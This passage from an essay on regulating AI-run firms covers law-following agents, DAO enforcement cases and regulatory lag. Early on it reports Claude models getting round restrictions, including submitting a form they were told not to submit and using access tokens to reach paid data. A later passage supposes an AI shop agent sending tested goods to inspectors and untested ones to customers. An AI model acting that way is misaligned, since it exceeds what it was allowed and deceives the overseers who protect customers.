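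Designing AI agents to obey the law avoids most of the problems with fines. An agent that refuses to skip safety tests will refuse even if the firm has no assets and no one would ever find out. The refusal also comes before any harm occurs. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is mainly about AI with government power, and argues that it should obey the law even when officials tell it not to. The agents running an automated firm would likewise need to obey the law even when the firm's owner tells them not to.

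Current models are not reliable enough for this. Anthropic's October report on the Philadelphia tip and similar incidents described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. In one case, a model was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens from a local government's website to reach data that normally costs money. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. A firm's agent would also need to know the law. Claudius did not know it when it agreed to the illegal onion contract.

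The owner's choice of model is a harder problem. If a model less inclined to follow the law would save the shop $40,000, the owner has a reason to use it, and can download one whose developer has no control over how people use it. A law could require every automated firm to use a law-following agent, but regulators would need a way to detect and punish firms that didn't comply. Such a requirement would be easier to enforce against the few companies that supply the leading models than against 100,000 shops.

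Agents that obeyed the law would still cause accidents. A shop could carry out every test the law requires and sell a heater with a fault that none of the tests detects. If the heater injured a customer and the shop had only $50,000, the customer would need the shop's insurance or its owner to pay any damages above that amount.

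## What happened when regulators pursued organisations with nobody in charge

A court can make an owner pay only if someone can find the owner. Some organisations that run on blockchains claim to have no owner, which makes them the closest test so far of a business that can't be regulated. American judges have mostly rejected that claim, but collecting money from these organisations or stopping their software has been much harder.

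### How a DAO works

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers store and keep identical. Anyone can publish a program on it, called a smart contract, which holds digital money and moves it when certain conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses these programs in place of a bank account and a company constitution. Its members hold tokens that give them votes, and if members with enough tokens vote for a proposal, such as changing a fee or paying a contractor, the programs can carry it out. Members appear on the blockchain only as strings of letters and numbers, and a DAO may have no office, directors or registration. Some founders thought regulators could not act against a DAO because they would have nobody to send legal papers to, nobody to fine and nothing to switch off.

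### The DAO

The first large example was The DAO. Investors bought tokens, and the money was supposed to fund projects whose earnings they would share. According to JD Supra's *Funds Talk* (2017), it raised about $150 million in May 2016, and a hacker then used a flaw in its code to steal about $50 million before it had funded any projects. Most of the people running the Ethereum blockchain agreed to rewrite the shared record so that investors could get their money back. People acting together can therefore sometimes override code that no one person can change, though Ethereum's users have not organised a similar rescue after later thefts.

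The SEC (2017) investigated The DAO and concluded that its tokens were securities. It warned that federal securities law applies to "virtual" organisations that sell digital assets. But it chose to publish a report instead of suing, so it served no papers and collected no money. The theft had already put The DAO out of business. The report clarified the law but did not test whether the SEC could enforce it against an organisation that refused to cooperate.

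### Ooki DAO

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, tested this five years later. From June 2019, a company called bZeroX ran software that let customers bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. bZeroX never registered with the CFTC or checked who its customers were. In August 2021 it transferred the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO.

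The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) quotes one of the founders explaining the plan to users on a call. When regulators asked the founders to comply, he said, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The founders gave the DAO their administrator keys. Whoever controls these keys can change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds. Token holders then voted on how to use them.

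On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a settlement with bZeroX and its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, that included a $250,000 penalty (CFTC, 2022). On the same day it sued the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together under a common name without forming a company. The CFTC counted everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member.

One of the CFTC's own commissioners did not defend the founders, but objected that making people liable for voting had no basis in the statute and would discourage them from taking part in running a DAO (Mersinger, 2022, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*). She had a point about incentives, because under the CFTC's definition a token holder who voted for better customer checks would be a member of the association, while one who ignored every vote would not.

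#### Serving papers through a chat box

The CFTC could not find an address or an officer for Ooki DAO, so it sent the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge Orrick approved this method on 3 October 2022 (Orrick, 2022).

Four groups from the cryptocurrency industry, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, then asked Orrick to reconsider. They argued that the DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Orrick rejected this in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), reasoning that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for the way it used the administrator keys, and the token holders now controlled the same keys.

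Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains why Orrick accepted service through the chat box. An appeal court had already allowed service by email on a business that had set itself up to be contacted only that way. Ooki DAO likewise seemed to prefer contact through its chat box and forum, and its members had a lively discussion about the papers, so they plainly knew about the case. Orrick also had the CFTC serve the founders, Bean and Kistner, after the agency's lawyers revealed at a hearing that both still held tokens.

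#### A judgment with nobody to pay it

Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. On 8 June 2023, Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California imposed a penalty of $643,542, the statutory maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations (*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). He also banned further violations and ordered the removal of the website. Ian McGinley, the CFTC's enforcement director, called the result a "sweeping victory" and said the order extended to companies providing web hosting or domain names (*Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, 2023).

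A default judgment carries limited weight as a precedent because the court accepts the plaintiff's factual claims without a trial, as Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out. Orrick described the DAO's absence as a strategic decision. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* offers a better explanation. Anyone who came forward would have had to pay for the defence and identify themselves as a token holder, from whom the CFTC might try to collect the whole penalty. Each member therefore had a reason to stay silent, whether or not the DAO had decided anything as a group.

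Ooki DAO may have had enough money to pay. Kramer Levin cite an unverified website that put its treasury at more than $3 million, over four times the penalty. But moving the money required the treasury's private keys, and Kramer Levin thought the people who held them were probably outside the United States. The CFTC could instead try to collect from individual voters, but it would first have to identify them. It had already settled with the founders, the obvious people to pursue.

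The order to remove the website also had limits, because smart contracts keep running without one and people with the right skills can reach them through other software. Orrick acknowledged that closing the website might be the only way to give his ban any effect. Closing it would at least keep out most ordinary customers, the people the rules exist to protect.

The case took eight and a half months from complaint to judgment, even though nobody defended it. That is quick for a financial regulator, but longer than the six months a disposable automated firm might last.

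### Lido DAO

Organisations without a leader may still have rich members. Lido DAO runs a service for owners of ether, Ethereum's currency. Owners who put up ether as collateral can earn rewards for checking transactions, but doing so alone requires 32 ether, worth about $99,000 in November 2024. Lido pools smaller amounts and pays 90% of the rewards to the ether's owners. It splits the other 10% equally with whoever checks the transactions.

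In December 2023, the investor Andrew Samuels sued Lido on behalf of himself and other buyers of its voting tokens. He had bought about 132 tokens and sold them at a loss, and he argued that Lido should have registered them as securities. *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al*, the federal judge's ruling (Chhabria, 2024), sets out the facts alleged in his complaint. One founder lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

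Lido did not respond, and in June 2024 the court allowed Samuels to serve it through public postings. CoinGape reported that token holders then began voting on whether to appoint an entity to answer the lawsuit. A company called Dolphin CL came forward and argued that Lido was autonomous software with no human management. Chhabria replied that, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees.

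On 18 November 2024, Chhabria ruled that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. Under California law, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to, and partners are personally liable for its debts. Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and a third firm, Dragonfly, had to stay in the case because Samuels had alleged that they helped run Lido or planned to. Chhabria dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged too little about what it did.

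Chhabria's ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether anyone owed Samuels money, or whether the partners were only the founders, the larger investors or everyone with a token. Even so, it makes helping to run an unregistered DAO riskier for a wealthy firm. Another Californian judge had taken a similar view of Ooki's token holders in March 2023, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a private suit over stolen funds. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* discusses that suit alongside the CFTC's case.

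Protos' *Burwick Law loses LIBRA lawsuit against Hayden Davis* reports that a judge permanently dismissed a suit over two cryptocurrency tokens. The defendants had argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs could not show that a project called Meteora was an entity anyone could sue.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash was a harder target than Ooki because nobody could change its main programs after the developers gave up that power in 2020. It is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay into a common pool run by these programs and later withdraw the same amount to a new address.

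In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use the service. Sanctions do not require a defendant to come to court, so the Treasury did not have to serve papers on anyone. Kramer Levin noted in 2023 that Tornado Cash was still operating.

A group of users challenged the sanctions. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

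*Van Loon* is the closest an American appeals court has come to accepting that some software has nobody in charge. But the ruling concerned the meaning of "property" in one statute, which Congress could amend. It did not protect programs that somebody can still alter, like Ooki's, or the people who built Tornado Cash.

Prosecutors charged one of those developers, Roman Storm, with three conspiracies. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports how each fared:

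| Charge | Result of the 2025 trial |
|---|---|
| Laundering money, including the proceeds of a hack linked to North Korea | Jury could not agree |
| Running an unlicensed money transmitting business | Guilty |
| Violating sanctions | Jury could not agree |

In March 2026, prosecutors asked to retry Storm in October on the two undecided charges, while he asked the judge to overturn his conviction. He faces up to five years in prison on the conviction and up to 40 on the other two charges, according to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*. Storm describes Tornado Cash as "a protocol I don't control", which may be true of the pools, but prosecutors said he kept operating the service after the Treasury imposed sanctions. A Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024.

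Imprisoning developers may discourage others from building similar services, but it does not stop programs that run without their developers. The government's aims have also changed. According to CryptoPotato, a senior Justice Department official wrote that the department would not target mixers for what their users did. Tornado Cash's continued operation since 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of what governments can do than its operation under sanctions.

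### Liability, money and closure

Regulators and plaintiffs can succeed in court without getting paid, and can get paid without stopping the activity.

| Target | Liability found? | Money collected? | Activity ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | No case brought | No | Yes, but because of the theft |
| bZeroX and its founders | Yes, by settlement | $250,000 penalty imposed | No, the DAO continued the business |
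| Ooki DAO | Yes, by default | $643,542 ordered, no payment reported | Website ordered closed, but the programs could keep running |
| Lido DAO and its investors | Not by November 2024 | Not by November 2024 | No, the suit sought compensation |
| Tornado Cash | Sanctions overturned, one developer convicted in the US | No fine on the service | No |

The clearest financial result was the settlement with bZeroX, an ordinary company, and two founders whom the CFTC could name. No authority in these cases is known to have collected a penalty from a DAO itself or shut down its smart contracts. Of the five steps in regulating a firm, regulators managed two, identifying it and finding someone liable, better than the founders of these organisations had expected. They had less success than their court victories suggest in imposing a sanction that hurts and stopping the harm in time.

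### Giving DAOs a legal form

Some governments have tried to make DAOs easier to deal with by letting them register. Wyoming's law allowing a DAO to become a type of LLC took effect in July 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022. Wyoming added another legal form in 2024 for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members.

A Wyoming DAO LLC must have a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers. Such an agent would have spared the CFTC three months of argument over whether it could serve papers through a chat box. The LLC's smart contracts must also be updatable. That matters more after *Van Loon*, because a court can order members to change a program only if someone can change it.

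American CryptoFed, the first DAO to register in Wyoming, shows how registering a DAO can help a regulator by giving it a named company to pursue from the start. American CryptoFed tried to register two tokens with the SEC in 2021, and the SEC began proceedings against it later that year, alleging that its filing was incomplete and misleading.

Registering a DAO as an LLC gives claimants a clear defendant, but it may also shield the richest potential defendants, because members of an LLC have limited liability. If Lido had been a Wyoming LLC, Samuels could have served it easily, but he would have had much more trouble making Andreessen Horowitz or Paradigm pay.

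The founders of bZeroX could have used Wyoming's law, which took effect about seven weeks before they handed over their keys. But they wanted a structure that regulators could not reach, so they had little reason to register voluntarily. Delaware's proposed AIC would have the same weakness. The risk of partnership liability may be a stronger reason to register, but mainly for members with money to lose.

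### How far the comparison carries

At nearly every step of these cases, authorities and plaintiffs relied on what people had said and done. A founder explained his motives on a recorded call, members discussed the lawsuit in a public forum, and investors announced that they would help govern Lido. A shop with an AI manager and one passive owner might produce none of this evidence, because the owner has no fellow members to persuade and no reason to tell anyone who owns it.

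But once investigators identify that owner, the law is simpler than for a DAO, because a court does not have to decide which of several thousand token holders count as members. The owner owes the shop's debts personally if they never formed a company, and if they did, the company is a clear defendant.

The reasoning in the Ooki case would probably also allow a regulator to serve papers on an online shop by email or chat, since the shop invites customers to contact it that way. But Orrick could point to human members discussing the lawsuit there. If only the AI agent read the message, there would be no such discussion, and a court would have to decide whether telling the agent gave its owner a fair chance to respond.

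The DAO cases help much less against a firm with no owner. Lawyers for Ooki's and Lido's supporters argued that each organisation was only software, and the judges answered by pointing to people who voted, controlled keys or worked for it. If the owner of the phone accessories shop disappeared and left the agent with its passwords and money, the same argument might be correct. A partnership needs at least two people and an association needs members, and the shop would have neither. Prosecutors could still pursue the person who started the agent, as they pursued Storm, but they would have to find that person and prove what that person knew.

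Stopping the shop should be much easier than stopping Tornado Cash. A smart contract stays on the blockchain with nobody paying for its upkeep, because users pay a fee each time they run it. An AI agent needs constant computing power, and if a cloud company provides it, the agent stops when that company closes the account. An owner could avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computers, but someone would have to house and power those computers, and the police could seize them.

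The shop also depends on ordinary shoppers, who will not learn to use special software to buy a charger. It would therefore lose far more business from an order to take down its website than a trading program used by experts would.

Shutting down the agent would not necessarily recover the money. If the shop kept its takings in a digital wallet, a court might know the exact balance but be unable to move the money without the key. A copy of the agent that had the key could use the money to open another shop the next day.

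## How long regulators took to respond to earlier kinds of business

The CFTC sued Ooki DAO more than three years after the founders' software opened for trading. Regulators have sometimes acted faster, confronting the first firms of a new kind within months, but they have usually needed years to write suitable rules and longer to get most firms to follow them. A four-year delay starting now would last until the end of 2030.

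### Four measures of delay

How long a response took depends on what counts as a response. The table uses four measures, each counted from the time the new kind of business first operated:

- the first enforcement action, when an authority formally orders a firm to stop, fines it or takes it to court;
- the first tailored rule, which a legislature or regulator wrote for this kind of business;
- general compliance, when most such firms operate under rules that somebody enforces;
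- the first serious harm, such as a death or a market crash.

| Business and starting date | First enforcement action | First tailored rule | General compliance | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British companies without a charter (boom of 1719) | About a year | About a year for a ban, 125 years for registration | After 1844 | About a year |
| Standard Oil trust (1882) | 8 years | 8½ years | 29 years | Gradual |
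| Uber in the United States (2010) | Under 5 months | 3 years 4 months | 7 years | 3 years 7 months |
| High-speed trading in the United States (1998) | 16 years | 12 years | 13 years | 12 years |
| Facebook's Libra (announced 2019) | None | None before it closed | Never launched | None |
| General-purpose AI in the EU (ChatGPT, 2022) | 4 months | 1 year 8 months | Not yet | No agreed date |

The measured delay depends partly on which starting date is chosen. High-speed trading became possible in 1998 but stayed marginal until about 2005, according to *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes from 2013. The first rule tailored to it came in 2010, 12 years after it became possible, about five years after it became common, and five weeks after it was involved in a crash.

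### British joint-stock companies

A joint-stock company raises money by selling shares that buyers can resell. In early eighteenth-century Britain, such a company needed a royal charter or an Act of Parliament to become a legal entity. During the boom of 1719 and 1720, promoters sold shares in many companies that had neither.

Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, banning companies from acting as corporations or issuing transferable shares without permission. In August, the government began proceedings against four companies that were using old charters for new kinds of business. Share prices collapsed that autumn. Historians disagree about whether Parliament wanted to protect investors or the South Sea Company, which was competing with other companies for investors' money.

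The ban came quickly but worked badly. Lawyers learned to imitate a company by having trustees hold the business's property, and prosecutors seldom used the Act. Parliament repealed it in 1825. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 finally let founders create a company by registering it and publishing information about it, and the Limited Liability Act 1855 protected shareholders from their company's debts.

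*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legal responses to new technology are often panicked and overreaching. The Bubble Act is a good example. A hurried ban on AI managers could have a similar result, with firms using human fronts as earlier businesses used trustees. The 1844 Act worked better because it gave honest founders an easy way to do openly what they were already doing.

### The American trusts

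Standard Oil's owners formed their trust in January 1882. Shareholders in dozens of oil companies gave their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business. Ohio sued the group's Ohio company in 1890, and that July Congress passed the Sherman Act, which banned combinations that restrained trade.

The new law achieved little at first. In 1895, the Supreme Court ruled that it did not apply to a company that controlled almost all American sugar refining, because manufacturing was not interstate commerce. Ohio's highest court had ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the group's trust in 1892, but New Jersey had begun to let companies own shares in other companies, and by 1899 the group had reorganised under a New Jersey company. The federal government sued that company in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in May 1911.

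Nearly 21 of the 29 years passed after Congress had acted. The delay came from the courts, from prosecutors' priorities and from a state that wanted Standard Oil's business. Nobody had trouble finding the company or its main owner, John D. Rockefeller. Action against an automated firm with a hidden owner could face the same delays, and the firm would also take time to find.

### Ride-hailing

Uber's co-founder Kalanick recalls in *Uber's Founding* (2010) that the company began operating in San Francisco on 31 May 2010. In October, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and the city's transport agency ordered it to stop. VentureBeat reports that they objected because it had no carrier permit and charged by distance. The company, then called UberCab, dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Its chief executive argued that the drivers already had state licences and that Uber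 only connected them with passengers.

Two competitors, Lyft and Sidecar, then started services in which people drove their own cars. The CPUC sent them similar letters in August 2012, and in November it announced fines of $20,000 for each of the three companies (CPUC, 2012). In January 2013 it suspended the fines and let all three operate while it wrote new rules. That summer, the Los Angeles Times article *Proposal would let ride-sharing firms operate in California* described the CPUC as a normally ponderous agency moving with "unusual speed".

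The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted rules for ride-hailing companies on 19 September 2013, nine months after it began work on them. In its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), the CPUC rejected Uber's argument that it had no authority over an internet service. The rules required companies to obtain a permit, run criminal checks on their drivers and carry insurance of at least $1 million per incident.

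The insurance rule was introduced fairly quickly and was fairly detailed, but it missed an ordinary part of the business, the time drivers spend waiting for requests. As CPUC (2013) described it, the cover applied when a driver was on the way to a passenger or carrying one. On 31 December 2013, an Uber driver who was waiting for a request hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco. Uber said he had not been providing its service at the time. In 2014, California's legislature passed a law covering waiting drivers.

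Colorado passed the first state law on ride-hailing companies in 2014, and 48 states and the District of Columbia had such laws by June 2017, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Uber had reached about 300 cities worldwide by mid-2015, before most of these laws existed.

#### Cities against states

In California, cities license taxis and the state regulates hired cars with drivers. In June 2013, Los Angeles ordered the three companies to stop and threatened to arrest their drivers. The companies replied that their agreements with the state let them continue, and the city withdrew the threat.

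Twenty Texas cities adopted rules for ride-hailing between 2014 and 2016, but a state law cancelled those rules in 2017. Mobility Lab reports that by August 2017, 33 states had explicitly overridden local rules and seven more had partly done so. NELP's *Uber State Interference* (2018), a critical account by groups that campaign for workers, attributes many of these laws to lobbying by Uber and Lyft. Changes in both the companies and the rules therefore led to general compliance.

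Uber also made enforcement harder with a program called Greyball, which identified officials trying to catch its drivers, showed them cars that did not exist and cancelled their rides. An AI agent running a shop could do something similar by sending a tested charger to a safety inspector and untested ones to other customers. It would not need staff willing to keep the trick secret.

#### Growing too big to ban

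Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use that term for what companies do when they enter a market where the law is unclear or against them and plan from the start to get it changed. Uber is their main example. They describe three newer tactics that such companies add to ordinary lobbying:

1. They start without permission, often by claiming that the law does not clearly cover them.
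2. They grow quickly, so that a ban would upset many people by the time regulators are ready to impose one.
3. They ask their customers to put pressure on politicians.

New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, faced the third tactic in 2015, when he proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a predicted 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and linked to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and de Blasio dropped the proposal.

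Barry and Pollman quote an investor, Yishan Wong, who reasoned that Airbnb could become a global business before governments finished debating, passing and enforcing new rules. Wong added that a company's officers risk little personally if the violation is minor, because the worst likely outcome is that lawsuits destroy the company. That was already true of founders with human staff, and an owner with 1,000 disposable companies would find it even easier to accept losing one.

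The tactic does not always work, and its success can be temporary. New York's council approved a cap on new ride-hailing vehicles in 2018. In France, Uber paid its drivers' fines and kept UberPop running despite a law against it, but suspended the service in July 2015 after the authorities detained two executives. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) also argues that this kind of lawbreaking has democratic benefits, because it lets the public react to a service before lawmakers decide what to do about it. That argument is more convincing for a cheaper taxi than for an untested charger, because buyers cannot see the charger's danger.

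This strategy would suit few automated firms. Few people would email City Hall to save one of 1,000 shops selling phone accessories. The strategy would better suit a company that sold the software for running such shops, because it could mobilise the owners, whose income would depend on it. Officials in Critch's version 1c face this kind of resistance on a much larger scale.

#### Are the drivers employees?

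Ride-hailing companies have treated their drivers as self-employed, and governments have still not settled whether that is correct. California passed a law in 2019 that would have made many drivers employees. The companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure exempting their drivers from the law, and voters approved it in November 2020. The state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024, 14 years after Uber's launch.

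The European Commission proposed a directive on platform work in December 2021. Two provisional deals collapsed before member states agreed on a text in March 2024 (Soler, *EU countries unblock deal on new rights for gig workers*, 2024). They then had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, though some others had adopted parts of the directive.

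The directive already bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how automated systems monitor and assess workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). It also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. If the law similarly presumed that an automated firm's owner controls its agent, regulators would not have to prove control in every case. The Commission can take the countries that are late to court, but that adds another step to a process that has already taken five years.

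### High-speed trading

High-speed traders use computers to buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down 9.16%. The exchanges had circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices fall too far, but these required a drop of at least 10%, so they were not triggered.

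The SEC approved new circuit breakers on 10 June 2010, 35 days after the flash crash. If a share in the S&P 500 index rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The SEC introduced the rule as a six-month trial, which let it act before it had finished investigating the crash. It extended the circuit breakers to the remaining listed shares in August 2011.

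The SEC could move quickly because it already supervised the exchanges and there were few enough of them to coordinate. It also chose a modest rule, because circuit breakers limit the damage from a sudden fall but don't restrict how fast anyone trades or show who caused the fall.

More ambitious measures took much longer. The SEC wanted a single record of orders and trades across the market so that it could reconstruct a crash, but firms only began submitting data for this record in 2020. In Europe, a parliamentary committee proposed requiring every order to stay open for at least half a second. London's financial industry and the British government opposed the plan, and the final law, which applied from January 2018, left out the requirement. The SEC brought its first manipulation case against a high-speed trading firm in October 2014.

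For automated firms, the equivalent of a circuit breaker might be an order pausing every shop that uses a faulty agent. Regulators could issue one quickly only if they already had the power to do so and knew which shops used the agent.

### Libra

On 18 June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency supported by a group that included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Facebook had more than two billion users, so the currency could almost immediately have become too big to ban. The same day, France's finance minister said Libra must not become a sovereign currency, and the chair of the US House Financial Services Committee asked Facebook to halt development.

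In October, two American senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe that joining Libra could bring closer scrutiny of their other payment business. All three left within days. The project changed its name to Diem, reduced its plans to a coin worth one dollar and found an American bank to issue it. It still could not persuade federal regulators, and sold its assets on 31 January 2022 without having launched.

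Officials took 31 months to stop Libra, but it harmed nobody in that time because it never operated. They did not need a new law because they already supervised the banks and payment companies the project depended on. Facebook had also published its plans a year before the intended launch and had no Libra users to mobilise. An owner planning 1,000 small shops would have no reason to give regulators that much warning.

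### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) reports that the proposal had received 303 responses by early August 2021, about half of them from businesses and their associations. The proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

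The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, 610 days after ChatGPT's launch. Its rules for companies that supply general-purpose models took effect a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act and nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch.

Regulators with existing powers acted sooner. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority could act because a general privacy law already covered ChatGPT, even though the law was written before the product existed. Product safety and consumer law could likewise cover many automated firms.

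The EU can also change a technology law fairly quickly, as it did when it amended the Act in 2026. But the Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, and it has no category for a company that AI manages. A court would have to fit such a company into the existing categories, much as the CPUC did with Uber.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". Karanai Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that some of the delay is deliberate. Regulators wait because early rules could hold back a useful technology, and because many new products fail before anyone needs to regulate them.

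Regulators who wait face the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. When a technology is new, governments can control it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and it has become hard to control. The California Public Utilities Commission dealt with this by giving ride-hailing companies temporary permission in return for basic safety measures, so it could learn about the business while supervising it.

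Other causes of delay have less to do with technology. *Closing the RegTech Lag Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation* (Packin and Bagby, 2020) lists competition between agencies, missing legal powers and Congress's reluctance to regulate. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* criticises the whole story of law falling behind technology for hiding the government's part in creating that technology. The history of the American trusts supports the view that delay can be a political choice, since prosecutors had a usable law for years before they brought the case that broke up Standard Oil.

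#### Evidence from many cases

Few researchers have measured regulatory lag across many technologies. The 2013 notes on regulatory lag found that most studies dealt with delays within industries that were already heavily regulated. For example, a 1979 study of American car insurance found that price changes took 21 months in states that regulated prices and 11 months in states that did not. According to the notes, more than a decade passed between the first illegal telephone devices and American legislation on computer hacking in the mid-1980s. A reader of the notes added that 23 years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the first federal aviation safety law.

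The time it takes to write a rule is better documented. The campaign group Public Citizen found that American agencies took about two and a half years on average to write an economically significant rule, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The Environmental Protection Agency averaged almost four years. Rules that began with an advance notice asking for comments averaged more than four years, perhaps because agencies use these notices for difficult subjects.

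That study measures time from when an agency first lists a planned rule, so it leaves out the time the agency took to notice the problem. If an American agency listed a rule on automated firms in January 2027 and moved at the average speed, it would finish the rule in mid-2029. If it issued an advance notice, it would probably finish in 2031.

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) uses the AI Act's dates in a simulation to compare two ways of reducing the harm from delay. Passing the law a year earlier reduced the total burden on society by 64%, while phasing it in over one year instead of two reduced it by 30%. The article treats this as a reason to favour early laws. But most of the difference arises because, as the model defines them, the first change moves the midpoint of the phase-in a year earlier and the second moves it only six months earlier.

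*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI in robots, proposes that governments record how long reports of a problem take to reach them and how long they then take to respond. Nobody has yet collected such figures for AI-run businesses.

### What makes a response fast or slow

The authorities that responded fastest in these cases already had power over the business or its partners. The SEC supervised the exchanges, Italy had a privacy regulator, and the CPUC could write to Uber within months because it already licensed hired cars. A visible crisis helped in 2010, though in 1720 Parliament passed its ban before the crash. It also helped when there were few firms to deal with. The CPUC had to negotiate with only three companies, and Libra had one main promoter.

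An automated shop fits this pattern only in part. A product safety regulator already has power over its chargers, and the shop probably needs a bank. But there could be thousands of such shops, and their harm might look like unrelated accidents. One house fire in each of 50 cities would get less attention than a stock market crash, unless investigators noticed that the same agent had bought every charger. If they did, the fires could become the visible crisis that makes governments act.

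Regulators were slow to respond to ride-hailing because it was popular, authority over it was divided, and its classification was disputed. Automated firms will probably be less popular than Uber, but authority over them is at least as divided. In the United States, a state registers the company, a federal agency may police its products, and no agency is responsible for finding out whether AI runs it. Classification could also be disputed, since an owner who occasionally approved a large purchase could deny that the business was automated. Rules that applied only to automated firms would therefore lead to more disputes than rules about the goods they sell.

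#### The cases nobody remembers

These examples are not a fair sample. People write about firms that escaped regulation for years or caused a disaster, and seldom about those that a regulator closed in their first month. The average delay across all new kinds of business may therefore be shorter than the table suggests.

Courts have stopped some well-known innovators fairly quickly. Napster, which let people share music files, started in June 1999. Record companies sued it that December, and it shut down in July 2001 after a court order. Aereo, which sent broadcast television over the internet, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2014, about two years after its launch, and went bankrupt. In both cases, large companies were losing money and could pay for the lawsuits. Customers with faulty chargers would have less to spend on legal action.

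Closing Napster did not end file sharing, because users moved to other services. Stopping one firm can therefore take much less time than stopping the whole activity, which fits Critch's argument that another firm will fill the gap.

### How many firms could appear during the delay

Nobody knows how quickly automated firms will spread, so the growth rates in the table below are assumptions for illustration. The table starts with 1,000 firms and shows how many there would be after delays of different lengths if their number doubled every year or every six months.

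| Length of the delay | Earlier example | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | From the 2010 crash to circuit breakers | 1,070 | 1,140 |
| 5 months | From Uber's launch to the first order to stop | 1,330 | 1,780 |
| 3 years 4 months | From Uber's launch to California's rules | 10,100 | 102,000 |
| 7 years | From Uber's launch to laws in 48 states | 128,000 | 16.4 million |

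The largest figure is more than three times the number of companies registered in the United Kingdom. Growth would surely slow long before reaching that number, because customers are hard to find and each American firm needs a tax number and probably a bank account. But the figures in the third row are possible in the near term. At the faster rate, a regulator that took as long as California did would start with 1,000 firms and finish with about 100,000.

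Online firms could also reach customers faster than Uber did. Uber had to recruit drivers in every new city, where local officials could see the cars. A shop that ships its goods can sell nationwide from its first day, and Andon's 15 businesses had websites and ways to take payment from the start.

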